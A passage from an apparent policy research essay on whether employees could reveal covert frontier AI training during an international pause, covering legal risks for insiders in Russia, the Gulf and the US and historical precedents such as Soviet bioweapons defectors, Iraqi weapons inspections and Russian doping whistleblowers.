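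Prosecutors could also choose the heavier charge, because answering questions could count as consultative help. A Russian court recently sentenced Nikolai Zyuzev, a Canadian-Russian man, to seven years in prison for treason because he had prepared analytical material at the request of unnamed foreign organisations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Canadian-Russian national jailed in Russia for seven years for treason*. A verifier would ask an engineer to do similar work.

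An interview arranged by the Russian government would be safer for the engineer because it would not be confidential, and confidentiality is part of the crime. But officials would know what the engineer had said, so the engineer would lose the protection that confidentiality normally gives an informant.

### Messages from the FSB

By September 2025, prosecutors had brought 101 cases of confidential cooperation to court, and 82 people had been convicted. In the first case, Pavel Pishchulin, a former prison service employee, got five years for corresponding with someone who, according to the verdict, was an FSB officer posing as a Ukrainian intelligence officer. Yevgeny Smirnov, a lawyer with the exiled rights group First Department, told Mediazona that over half of these cases follow a similar pattern.

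An engineer who gets a message from a verifier therefore cannot easily tell who wrote it. Going to a journalist instead may not help. Nika Novak, a reporter in Chita, was sentenced to four years in prison for working with a project of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Prosecutors can also replace the charge with a more serious one later. The Moscow Times' *Russia Jails Prominent Human Rights Lawyer 12 Years for Treason* (2026) reports that they first accused Maria Bontsler, a human rights lawyer in Kaliningrad, of confidential cooperation and then of treason, and that a court gave her 12 years.

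Article 275.1 exempts people from criminal liability if they promptly tell the authorities about the contact, have carried out no task for the foreigner and have committed no other crime. A frightened engineer would therefore have a strong reason to report the contact, and a real verifier would then lose its source.

### Scientists in prison

Prosecutions for treason and related offences have risen steeply in Russia. First Department counted 273 convictions in the first half of 2026, compared with 170 in all the years before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Memorial's *Number of ‘high treason’ and ‘espionage’ cases this year exceeds total* (2026) gives the average sentence as nearly 16 years. Official figures are lower. Many of these cases concern the war and have nothing to do with research. About a quarter of those convicted were Ukrainian nationals, and by the second quarter over 40%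 of defendants also faced terrorism charges.

The prosecutions of scientists are more relevant to AI staff. Over 11 years the FSB pursued 11 physicists who worked on hypersonic flight, and three of them have died. In May 2026, after a closed trial, a court sentenced the last two, Valery Zvegintsev, aged 82, and Vladislav Galkin, to 12 and a half years in prison each. According to Kommersant, the case presumably began with an article they had published in a foreign journal (Meduza, *Russia sentences 2 hypersonic researchers to 12.5 years in prison*, 2026). Supporters say the security services had approved the men's publications and conference trips in advance (Trevelyan, *Two Russian hypersonic scientists get long jail terms at closed-door treason trial*, 2026).

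Even official permission may not protect a scientist. After the first arrests in Novosibirsk, young researchers asked the regional FSB what they could safely do. The FSB told them, roughly, to work well and do nothing bad, according to T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* (2026). Colleagues also have reason to inform on one another. Aleksandr Kuranov, who testified against at least one other physicist, got seven years in prison, while those who refused to cooperate got 12 or more.

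None of the 11 is known to have reported wrongdoing, so these cases don't show how a whistleblower would be treated, though the treatment would probably be no milder. The arrests have also extended beyond hypersonics specialists near retirement. In June 2026 officers arrested Maxim Kravchuk, a 35-year-old aerodynamics specialist. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Judge Orders Detention of Space Researcher on Treason Allegations* (2026) reports that he is at least the fourth scientist from his institute to face treason charges since 2019.

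Russia is also reducing the number of foreigners a researcher might meet. A 2025 law requires organisations to coordinate civil research involving foreigners with the FSB. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2025) explain in *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* that the rules apply to state-funded institutes from April 2026 and to everyone else from September 2028. When they wrote, the government had not yet published the list of fields covered, so it was unclear whether AI would be included.

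### Sber and Yandex

Russia's two main AI developers have different owners. Sber, the country's largest bank, develops the GigaChat models. The Finance Ministry owns 50% of Sber plus one voting share, according to AKM's *The Savings Bank intends to allocate 850.2 billion rubles*. Covert training at Sber might still begin without the Kremlin's knowledge, but an engineer there could reasonably assume the state had approved it.

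The search company Yandex is formally private. Its growth worried the Kremlin in the 2000s, and Sberbank received a special share that let it block major ownership changes. *Russia's Yandex Proposes New Governance Structure Amid Kremlin Pressure* recounts that in 2019 Yandex proposed passing this share to a foundation run by 11 Russian citizens. Foreign ownership ended in 2024, when the Dutch parent company sold the Russian business. The Bell's *Yandex* reports that Sergey Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, oversaw the search for buyers. By July 2025 the largest shareholders were the managers, with 16.3%, and investor Alexander Chachava's company, with 16.03%. Yandex (2025) said that nobody had a controlling stake.

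So a company breach of the pause is more plausible at Yandex than at Sber. Reporting one in Russia would still be difficult, because the country has no general whistleblower law, and in 2019 parliament rejected a bill to protect people who report corruption.

### Leaving Russia

Most Russian engineers can leave the country more easily than leading AI staff in China can. Russia's digital minister said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the total, had left that year. Some Yandex staff moved to the part of the company that became Nebius, a cloud business based in Amsterdam. An engineer in Moscow may therefore have several former colleagues abroad who could put them in touch with a verifier.

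People with access to state secrets are worse off, because leaving the country despite a state travel restriction can bring up to three years in prison. Those who do leave remain vulnerable through their relatives and property. Sergey Irin, a former Yandex employee, moved to Turkey and then Sri Lanka, but police arrested him in May 2024 when he came back to see his family. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison for donating $500 to the Ukrainian army, according to Meduza's *‘He continues to support them’* (2025). In July 2026 parliament passed bills to cut exiled critics off from online banking, property sales and consular services, according to The Moscow Times' *State Duma Passes ‘Civic Death’ Bills Cutting Off Exiled Critics* (2026).

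### State developers in the Gulf

In the Gulf, the rulers often run the AI developers. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirates' national security adviser and a brother of the president, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. Its shareholders include Mubadala, a state investment fund, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. The Technology Innovation Institute, which develops the Falcon models, belongs to an Abu Dhabi government research council. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched Humain in May 2025. He chairs both the company and the Public Investment Fund, which set it up.

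This leaves little room for a company breach, at least one that top management knows about. An engineer who complained about Humain to the highest authority in the country would be complaining to the company's chairman. Reporting within the country could still stop a team that had deceived the company's leaders.

### Jobs, residence and secrecy

Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the Emirates' population and about two-fifths of Saudi Arabia's. Most need an employer to sponsor their residence permit, and their spouses' and children's permits usually depend on theirs. When an employer in the Emirates dismisses someone, the family typically has between one and six months to find another sponsor or leave. A court can also stop a person with unpaid debts from leaving, which is a real danger for someone who loses a salary while still owing a bank loan.

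Senior AI staff are often better protected. The Emirates' ten-year "golden" visa and Saudi Arabia's premium residence permit don't depend on one employer. Since 2021 many foreign workers in Saudi Arabia have also been able to change jobs or leave the country without their employer's consent. A Pakistani technician on an ordinary permit, who may be supporting several relatives, has much more to lose than a well-paid Canadian researcher with a golden visa, who risks a career in Abu Dhabi but probably not the right to live there.

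Employees who report in the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia can face criminal charges. The Emirates' 2021 cybercrime law sets a minimum of six months in prison for using the internet to disclose confidential information learned at work, and much longer terms for leaking confidential government data. It also sets a minimum of one year for spreading false news online that contradicts official announcements. An engineer who publicly disputed the government's declaration about a data centre could face that charge unless a court accepted that the report was true. In Saudi Arabia, a 2011 law allows up to 20 years in prison for disclosing classified information.

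Emirati and Saudi authorities have used harsh laws against foreigners, and British citizenship has evidently helped some detainees more than others. In 2018 an Emirati court sentenced Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student, to life in prison for spying. The president pardoned him within a week, after strong British pressure. Saudi Arabia arrested Ahmed al-Doush, a British bank analyst, at Riyadh airport in 2024, and a court sentenced him to ten years, apparently over a deleted social media post and his contact with a critic's family.

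Gulf citizens have no other country to return to, and their families are within the government's reach. After Saad Aljabri, a former senior Saudi intelligence official, fled to Canada, the authorities detained two of his adult children, and a court sentenced them to nine years and six and a half years in prison. Employees who report anonymously may also be identified later. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as a Saudi agent after he looked up the private details of government critics. A verifier's staff would be an obvious target for the same kind of recruitment.

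### Whistleblower rules that stop short of AI training

On paper, both Gulf states protect whistleblowers better than Russia does. A 2024 Saudi law set up a programme to protect people who report serious crimes, as well as witnesses, experts and victims. Prosecutors can hide a whistleblower's identity, provide guards or arrange a different workplace. But reporting a training run would qualify only if Saudi Arabia had made breaking the pause a serious crime.

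The Emirates' strongest whistleblower protections apply in two financial free zones, which have their own civil and commercial law. The Dubai International Financial Centre protects people who report suspected breaches of its laws in good faith, and its financial regulator has had a separate scheme for the firms it supervises since 2022. Abu Dhabi Global Market adopted broader whistleblower regulations in 2024, which cover companies registered in the zone, including those outside finance.

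An AI developer could fall under the rules if it registered in either zone, but the registered entity may be a holding company while the engineers work for a subsidiary outside the zone. The rules also protect only reports about breaches of particular laws, none of which limits the size of a training run. Dubai's zone does regulate AI systems that handle personal data, so an engineer could be protected for reporting that a model had misused customers' records, but not for reporting that it was too large. The rules are meant for reports to the company and local authorities. Federal criminal law still applies inside both zones, so someone who wrote to a foreign verifier could be prosecuted under the cybercrime law.

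### Why outsiders may see more in the Gulf

The best evidence that foreign staff can expose a secret Gulf programme comes from Project Raven, an Emirati hacking operation that employed former American intelligence officers. One of them, Lori Stroud, found that it was spying on Americans and complained to her managers. They suspended her and took her passport, but two months later she was able to go home, where she talked to the FBI. In January 2019 she and other former staff told Reuters about the project. It became public because the people who knew about it could live in another country. But by then it had been running for years, so a disclosure that late would have come far too late to stop a training run.

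American companies also have their own people at Gulf data centres. G42 is building a large campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate its first section, Stargate UAE. In Saudi Arabia, Humain has agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and xAI. Neither the UAE nor Saudi Arabia makes advanced AI chips, so both need foreign suppliers to deliver, install and repair them. American export approvals carry security and reporting conditions, so suppliers have a reason to notice if chips go missing. Most Western technology companies left Russia or stopped sales there in 2022, and an engineer who repairs smuggled chips there is unlikely to report them to the manufacturer.

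This visibility has limits. Suppliers that want more contracts may prefer not to ask what the chips are computing. A Gulf government planning covert training would presumably keep it away from the American sections of the campus. American staff would report to Washington, so if China were the verifier, it would have to rely on what the Americans chose to pass on. It might also worry that American companies were using the Gulf to train models they couldn't train at home.

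### How much each country could train in 2026

China is the only one of the four states whose own developers train models near the frontier. Herman Gref, who runs Sber, put Russian models about half a year behind Chinese ones and blamed a shortage of computing power, according to Компьютерра's *Российским ИИ-моделям не хватает вычислительных мощностей для конкуренции с Китаем* (2026). His estimate is probably generous, since he heads a developer. BFM.ru's *Директор по развитию ИИ в «Яндексе»* (2026) reports that participants at a Russian security conference expected the gap to widen. In October, Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex data centres, adding to shortages of chips and electricity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

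Russia could nevertheless break a strict pause. The largest Yandex supercomputer in the public rankings of 2021 had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, they would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit proposed by Scher and colleagues in about two months. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, closer to the frontier, would take them 16 years. Russia has presumably acquired more chips since, and some may not be on any public list. T-invariant's *Sunny peak of Sparrow Hills* (2024) found that Moscow State University had kept its newest supercomputer out of the world rankings, although it was apparently powerful enough to qualify.

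The Emirates passed the same limit in 2023, when the Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters, on 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). At the usual estimate of six operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The institute rented the chips through Amazon, so an American supplier could have seen roughly how large the job was.

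Both Gulf states could now attempt much larger training runs. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. With that many chips, again at 40% of top speed, either company could complete a 10²⁶ run in about a month. How soon they could do this depends on chip deliveries and on whether they have enough people who know how to manage such a run. Humain is the less experienced of the two, and its best-known model, ALLaM, is fairly small. Both companies would need to hire foreign experts, who are the people most able to leave and report the run.

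| | China | Russia | Emirates | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient at home | Central government, for a company breach | Authorities, with no general whistleblower law | Employer, police or free-zone bodies | Prosecutors, for serious crimes |
| Legal risk of telling a verifier | Usually five to ten years | Three to eight years for cooperation; 12 to life for treason | At least six months for work secrets; far more for government data | Up to 20 years for classified information |
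| Ability to leave | Leading staff need approval | Open to most, but not to many with access to secrets | Good for most foreigners, barring debts or a travel ban | Similar, with greater danger to citizens' families |
| Foreign presence | Few foreign staff or owners | Very little since 2022 | Many foreign staff and US partners | Many foreign staff; US partnerships are newer |

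## What insiders revealed about earlier secret state programmes

The disclosures from China concerned either companies or state secrets that no treaty covered. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its work on them, which is the kind of breach a verifier would fear most during a pause. This is the best-documented precedent for a state-ordered breach, and insiders did much to expose it. Other insiders later revealed Russian chemical weapons research and state-run doping. In Iraq, inspectors tried to interview scientists about weapons that turned out not to exist.

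### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. Britain's original draft provided for verification, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed this from the final text. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) attributes the treaty's failure to detect Soviet cheating to the lack of verification and to its reliance on states' reports about themselves.

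At about the time they signed, Soviet leaders decided to make new weapons with genetic engineering. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, lists six reasons for the decision, including the programme's good chance of staying secret. Much of the work went to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug company. Nearly 50 institutes and factories worked on the weapons under civilian cover, in addition to five military sites, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology.

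Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy director, told the US Congress in *Terrorist and Intelligence Operations* (Alibek, 1998) that more than 60,000 people were working on biological weapons by the late 1980s, about 32,000 of them under him. They had stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax and dozens of tons of plague and smallpox. These figures come from one man, but he was in a better position to know than anyone else who has spoken publicly.

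### How 60,000 people kept a secret

Most of these people could not have exposed the programme because they did not know its purpose. The Soviet government gave every secret activity a "legend", a cover story of peaceful or defensive work, as Zilinskas (2006) explains in *The Anti-Plague System and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program*. A local official curious about an institute would be told that its research was defensive and therefore secret. Only staff with a special clearance officially knew the truth. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had this clearance.

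More people must have guessed what the work was for. Igor Domaradsky, a senior Biopreparat scientist, later said that only someone very naive could have failed to understand. But the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the scientists a reason to approve of the work. All the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and a colleague asked about this had attended KGB briefings which claimed that the United States was doing the same. Some found the briefings crude, but they had no way to check them. A Chinese engineer who heard that the Americans were cheating on a pause would have better access to foreign news, but would still be unable to see inside an American data centre.

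Legitimate research also served as cover. Alibek described a plan from the late 1980s to move the official Soviet smallpox collection to Vector from a Moscow institute that did no weapons work. Vector was already studying smallpox as a weapon, and the move would give it an innocent reason to have the virus. An AI developer could similarly use a safety test as cover for training a stronger model.

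Western governments did get warnings. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. But Davis (1999), who had worked in British defence intelligence, recalls in *Nuclear blindness* that after 1972 the West had closed intelligence desks, cut budgets and let its specialists move on or retire. Davis adds that a senior British official still called the biological threat nebulous in 1979, after the accident.

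### Pasechnik and Alibek

Vladimir Pasechnik directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. During a visit to France in late 1989, he walked into the British embassy in Paris and asked for asylum. By then the treaty had been in force for more than 14 years. British intelligence confirmed his identity within hours and flew him to England. Most accounts date the defection to October, but Zilinskas's later study dates it to March 1989.

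According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), Pasechnik said that for a long time he had not known that his work violated the treaty, and that he had repeatedly tried to move research to civilian uses. If this is true, even the head of a major institute could help violate the treaty without knowing it. The Soviet press had reported that the treaty was in force but left out the article that said what it banned.

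By the mid-1980s the American and British governments had collected a lot of intelligence about the programme. But David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in the later inspections, wrote that it took Pasechnik's defection to get the attention of top politicians. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002) credits Pasechnik with the first sufficiently credible account of what the programme was doing and how large it was. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, the programme was ten times the size that the two countries' intelligence services had estimated.

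The two governments complained to Moscow privately in May 1990. Alibek had to deliver the Soviet denial to the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov. By Alibek's account, Karpov replied that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that none of the denial was true. President Mikhail Gorbachev then agreed to let American and British experts visit four institutes, but the two sides spent months negotiating the terms. That gave the institutes' staff time to clean up and rehearse their cover stories.

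When the visitors arrived in January 1991, their hosts cited quarantine rules to keep them out of some laboratories. At one institute, technicians admitted they were working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. Staff at Pasechnik's former institute said machines for milling germs into fine powder were for grinding salt. Kelly found many of these explanations neither candid nor credible. The visitors could recognise a bad explanation largely because Pasechnik had told them what each site did.

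Alibek helped to deceive the visitors. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team that inspected American sites, and by his account the visit convinced him that the United States had given up its weapons. He resigned and fled to the United States with his family in 1992 (Alibek and Handelman, *Biohazard*, 1999). He knew about more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik did, and he could confirm that the Soviet side had lied during the visits.

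### What the defectors' evidence changed

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme and admitted that it had existed. In September Russia agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site. The visits in 1993 and 1994 supported Pasechnik's account, and some equipment was gone. Kelly was unsure whether to credit the visits for this, because the economic collapse had also pushed institutes towards civilian work. Russia never opened its military sites, and by 1996 the process had ended. Under Vladimir Putin, officials went back to claiming that the research had always been defensive.

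The defectors also had lucky timing. Gorbachev had secretly ordered cuts in 1987, before either man left, and the Soviet Union collapsed two years after Pasechnik's defection. Kelly thought no such investigation could have taken place earlier. A verifier with equally good evidence about a confident, stable government may get only a denial.

Insiders' accounts also leave a large gap, because everything publicly known about the programme comes from people in its civilian half. According to Zilinskas, none of the military officers and officials who ran it has spoken about it except to deny it or its purpose, and the documents are still secret. This matters for a pause because a government could assign covert training to the armed forces from the start.

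### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov spoke out without leaving Russia. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. He knew what the institute was making because his job was to make sure that no traces escaped that foreign spies could detect. In October 1991 he published an article that attracted little notice, but he lost his job over it. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the newspaper Moscow News that the institute had developed a new nerve agent, deadlier than any in the American arsenal, while Moscow was negotiating a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. Mirzayanov also talked to an American reporter.

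Security officers arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing state secrets. He was jailed twice and refused to take part in his closed trial. The charges depended on unpublished rules about what counted as a state secret, but under the new constitution of December 1993 the state could not enforce unpublished laws affecting people's rights. Foreign scientists and politicians campaigned for him. Vladimir Uglev, who had helped to create the agents, publicly confirmed his account and threatened to publish a formula if the court convicted him. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994, and Mirzayanov later moved to the United States.

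The authorities more or less admitted that his story was true when they prosecuted him for revealing secrets. A secrecy ruling against a Chinese engineer would have the same effect if a verifier heard about it, so officials would have a reason to keep the trial closed or to bring a different charge, such as theft.

Mirzayanov was unusually well protected for someone the police could still arrest. Russia in 1992 had a free press, a government that wanted Western help and a legal system that was still being rewritten. Few of these conditions exist in China or in today's Russia.

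His disclosure also had little effect for a long time. Russia joined the chemical weapons ban without declaring the agents, known as Novichoks. According to a leaked cable, the US State Department told its diplomats in 2009 to avoid discussing Mirzayanov's memoir, perhaps because it didn't want the formulas to spread. After someone used a Novichok to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, the ban's members added the agents to its list of controlled chemicals in 2019, 27 years after the Moscow News article.

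### Resolution 1441 and the Iraqi scientists

Unlike Pasechnik, who had to arrange his own escape, Iraqi scientists could in theory leave with the UN's help. On November 8, 2002, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had disarmed. UNMOVIC, a UN commission led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, checked for biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked for nuclear weapons work.

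UN Security Council Resolution 1441 required Iraq to name everyone connected with its past and present weapons programmes and to give inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview. The inspectors alone could decide whether Iraqi officials were present. They could also hold interviews outside Iraq and help interviewees travel there with their families. The resolution bound the Iraqi government, but it could not force frightened scientists to accept an interview abroad.

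Inspections began on November 27, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry (2010). By late January, UNMOVIC had asked 11 people in Baghdad for private interviews, and all had insisted that an Iraqi official be present. Requests rose to 13 without a single private interview, according to UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says*. One biologist came alone but then rejected UNMOVIC's terms (UN News, 2003).

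The first private interview took place on February 6, 2003, 71 days after inspections began. VOA's *UN Inspectors Conduct Private Interviews with Iraqi Scientists* (2003) reported that it lasted three and a half hours and came one day after Colin Powell, the US Secretary of State, presented the American case against Iraq to the Security Council. No official was in the room, but the interview was not kept secret. Saddam Hussein's science adviser announced it at a press conference while it was still going on. Dawn's *Scientist accepts private interview* (2003) reported that a source at the Iraqi office that dealt with the inspectors gave reporters the scientist's name.

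Two more followed the next day, one with a senior scientist and one with a missile expert, but by February 18 the total was still three, Reuters reported. UNMOVIC would not accept interviews that the scientists recorded, because it thought a tape recorder inhibited them as much as a government minder did. On March 7 Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and that ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq was under heavy pressure and had begun to encourage people to accept, which probably explains the late increase more than the scientists' courage does.

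The IAEA compromised more. It interviewed 17 people of its own choosing. At first, interviewees refused to talk without an Iraqi observer. Later ones came alone but asked for the interview to be taped, and eventually two agreed to talk without a recording. In a passage quoted in the Iraq Inquiry's report, the agency said most of the interviews had significantly improved its understanding. This is some evidence that imperfect interviews are worth having, at least on technical questions that an inspector can check against documents.

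UNMOVIC never interviewed anyone abroad. The Bush administration urged it to seek defections, and some American officials wanted to remove unwilling scientists by force. Blix answered, "We are not going to abduct anybody" (Nadis, *Spiriting away scientists*). The resolution did not define "family members". A scientist might have been able to take a wife and children abroad, but would still have had parents, brothers and cousins in Baghdad. Blix said on March 7 that he would soon ask for interviews abroad, but the inspectors left on March 18, two days before the American-led invasion.

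### Why silence did not prove guilt

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no active stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Most of the scientists who refused private interviews had therefore not been protecting a secret arsenal.

They had other reasons to refuse. Powell claimed that Saddam had ordered officials to treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Much of Powell's speech proved wrong, including the parts based on the lies of a defector known as Curveball, but such a threat would have been in character for Saddam. His son-in-law Hussein Kamel, the former head of the weapons programmes, had defected to Jordan in 1995. Kamel went home the next year after being pardoned, and was killed within days. Scientists also had reason to distrust the inspectors, since American intelligence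 had used an earlier UN inspection team to spy on Iraq. Blix suggested that some people may have wanted a witness to prove that they had said nothing their government would dislike.

Refusing an interview is evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty people refuse more often than innocent ones. In Baghdad almost everyone had a reason to refuse, so the refusals were very weak evidence of weapons. A few scientists did have something to hide. Mahdi Obeidi, who had led work on enriching uranium, had buried centrifuge parts and plans in his garden, and he handed them to the Americans only after Saddam fell. But the parts and plans were left over from a programme that had stopped in 1991.

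Kamel told UN inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its banned weapons. He was essentially right, but nobody could confirm it because Iraq had destroyed them in secret and kept poor records. A developer that had stopped training could have the same difficulty proving it if its engineers were too frightened to speak and its logs were incomplete.

### Russia's doping whistleblowers

Russia's doping programme was a far less serious matter, but it too secretly broke international rules that the state had accepted. Vitaly Stepanov worked for Russia's anti-doping agency. In 2010 he began telling the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which sets the international rules, that Russian officials were helping athletes to cheat. WADA said it had no power at the time to investigate inside Russia, and passing his claims to the Russian authorities could have exposed him.

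An investigator at WADA eventually put Stepanov in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a German television journalist. Stepanov's wife Yuliya, an 800-metre runner who had doped, secretly recorded coaches and other athletes talking about drugs. The couple left Russia with their young son before Seppelt's film appeared in December 2014. A WADA commission confirmed the main allegations in November 2015, and the world athletics federation suspended Russia that month. Stepanov had first approached WADA almost six years earlier, and for most of that time the agency had no good way to act on his information.

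The commission also accused Grigory Rodchenkov, who ran Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, of destroying 1,417 urine samples before its investigators could examine them. He resigned and flew to Los Angeles. In May 2016 he told The New York Times how Russia had cheated at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi. He had given sports officials a mixture of three steroids for the athletes. At night his staff passed the athletes' sample bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall. FSB officers opened the supposedly tamper-proof caps, and the staff replaced the urine with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier.

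Rodchenkov had taken part in the fraud and had reason to blame others, so his word alone would have been weak evidence. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA asked to investigate, tested Rodchenkov's account against physical evidence. His team found scratches inside the bottle caps. Some samples contained more salt than a human body can produce, because staff had added salt to make the clean urine match the original readings. Two samples from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. McLaren also had emails in which officials decided which positive tests to hide. He concluded that more than 1,000 athletes had benefited between 2011 and 2015.

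It was easier to prove that the Russian doping scheme existed than to prove which athletes had used it. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport cleared 28 athletes because the evidence against them as individuals was too weak.

The last important evidence came from a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database, which a whistleblower gave WADA in 2017. When Russia handed over the official version in January 2019, WADA found that hundreds of suspicious test results were missing from it. Someone had also inserted fake messages to make Rodchenkov look like an extortionist. A verifier with an early copy of a data centre's training logs could likewise catch a developer who later altered them. Russian authorities have charged Rodchenkov and sought his extradition, and he lives in hiding in the United States.

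### Delay, escape and documents

| Source | Where they spoke | How long it took | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasechnik | Britain | Over 14 years after the treaty took effect | Satellite images, site visits and later Alibek's account |
| Mirzayanov | Moscow | About 20 years after the research began | A colleague's account and the prosecution itself |
| Iraqi scientists | Baghdad | 71 days to the first private interview | Documents and inspections |
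| The Stepanovs | Germany, then the United States | Almost five years from first report to broadcast | Secret recordings |
| Rodchenkov | United States | 27 months after the Sochi Olympics | Bottles, urine, DNA, emails and a database |

Most of the people who gave damaging evidence about their government did so from abroad, where another government or a foreign journalist took them seriously. Pasechnik could reach the embassy only because the Soviet authorities trusted him enough to let him travel to France. China's approval system for leading AI staff would give officials a chance to stop a trip like his, although the Soviet authorities had the same chance and mistakenly let him go.

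Documents mattered less in the Soviet case than one might expect. Pasechnik was senior and knew in detail about places that inspectors could visit. Rodchenkov's credibility depended much more on evidence that others could examine in a laboratory. An engineer who tells a verifier which building to visit may be more useful than one who brings a stolen file that could be forged, but only if the verifier has the right to enter it.

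### How AI training differs

A covert training run would need far fewer people than the Soviet programme. In judging how well that programme kept its secret, the number of people who knew its purpose is more relevant than the 60,000 figure. If the share of cleared staff was the same everywhere as at Vector, about 430 people officially knew. Over roughly 14 and a half years, that comes to about 6,200 person-years of knowledge, with one publicly known defector. A six-month covert run with 300 informed staff would come to 150 person-years. At the Soviet rate, the chance that one of them defected during the run would be about 2.4%.

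This estimate is very crude because it rests on a single defection, a workforce figure from the programme's peak and one institute's clearances. Counting the many people without clearance who had guessed the truth and kept quiet would make the real rate lower. But most Chinese engineers have more chances to travel or contact foreigners than Soviet citizens had, and engineers would almost certainly notice that they were training a very large model. The true chance for a training run could easily be several times higher. Even so, a verifier has no reason, based on the Soviet record, to expect that one of 300 people will probably talk.

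Training also leaves less physical evidence than the Soviet germ weapons programme did. The visitors of 1991 saw chambers for testing germ aerosols, which were hard to explain innocently, and an accident at Sverdlovsk had killed dozens of people. The chips used for a covert training run also do ordinary work, so the main traces are digital: the model, the logs and the messages between staff. These are easier to destroy than a 20,000-litre fermenter, but also much easier to copy, and one engineer could carry them out.

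From a report that arrives after the training run has ended, the verifier would still learn that a dangerous model exists and that the pause has failed, but the violator would already have the model. The inspections in Iraq illustrate how hard it is to get information sooner. Inspectors were already in the country with the legal right to interview anyone they chose, and an invasion force was gathering nearby. The inspectors still needed 71 days to hold one private interview, which is most of a three-month training run.

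## How well employee reporting works in open societies

Covert training at an American AI company would not necessarily come out soon, even though its engineers have a free press, independent courts and an open border. Companies in democracies have kept serious secrets for years. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. No employee is known to have told a regulator until after outside researchers had measured the real emissions in 2014. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimate that only about a third of frauds at large American listed companies come to light.

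Employees find many of the frauds that become known. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 report that found whistleblowers had detected 43% of frauds in private companies, while professional auditors had detected 19%. The 2007 report came from a group that campaigns for whistleblowers, and its figures cover only frauds that were detected.

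### What the law protects in December 2026

Two laws now protect some AI staff who report their employers, and a third is before the US Congress:

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblowing Directive | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Has covered the EU's AI Act since August 2026 | A bill |
| Whom it protects | Employees, but not contractors | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
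| What they may report | Breaches of SB 53; for some staff, also catastrophic risks | Breaches of the AI Act | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses, and failures to respond to a serious danger |
| To whom | California's attorney general, federal authorities or the company | The company or a public authority, and sometimes the press | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the company |
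| Does breaking a voluntary pause count? | Yes, if the company's published safety framework includes the pause; otherwise perhaps | Not by itself | Only if the employee reasonably believes it creates a serious danger |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those that also earn over $500 million a year must publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework included a pause, training in secret would break the law and any employee could report it. However, a developer may change its framework and publish the change up to 30 days later, and a short training run could finish before then. The framework also doesn't have to cover models trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, so a promise not to train them might not be enforceable.

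SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic had secretly kept training throughout the six-week delay Amodei announced, an employee could plausibly report the announcement as a false statement. If Anthropic had meant to wait but quietly changed its mind in the second week, the announcement would have been true when he made it, and the employee would have a weaker case.

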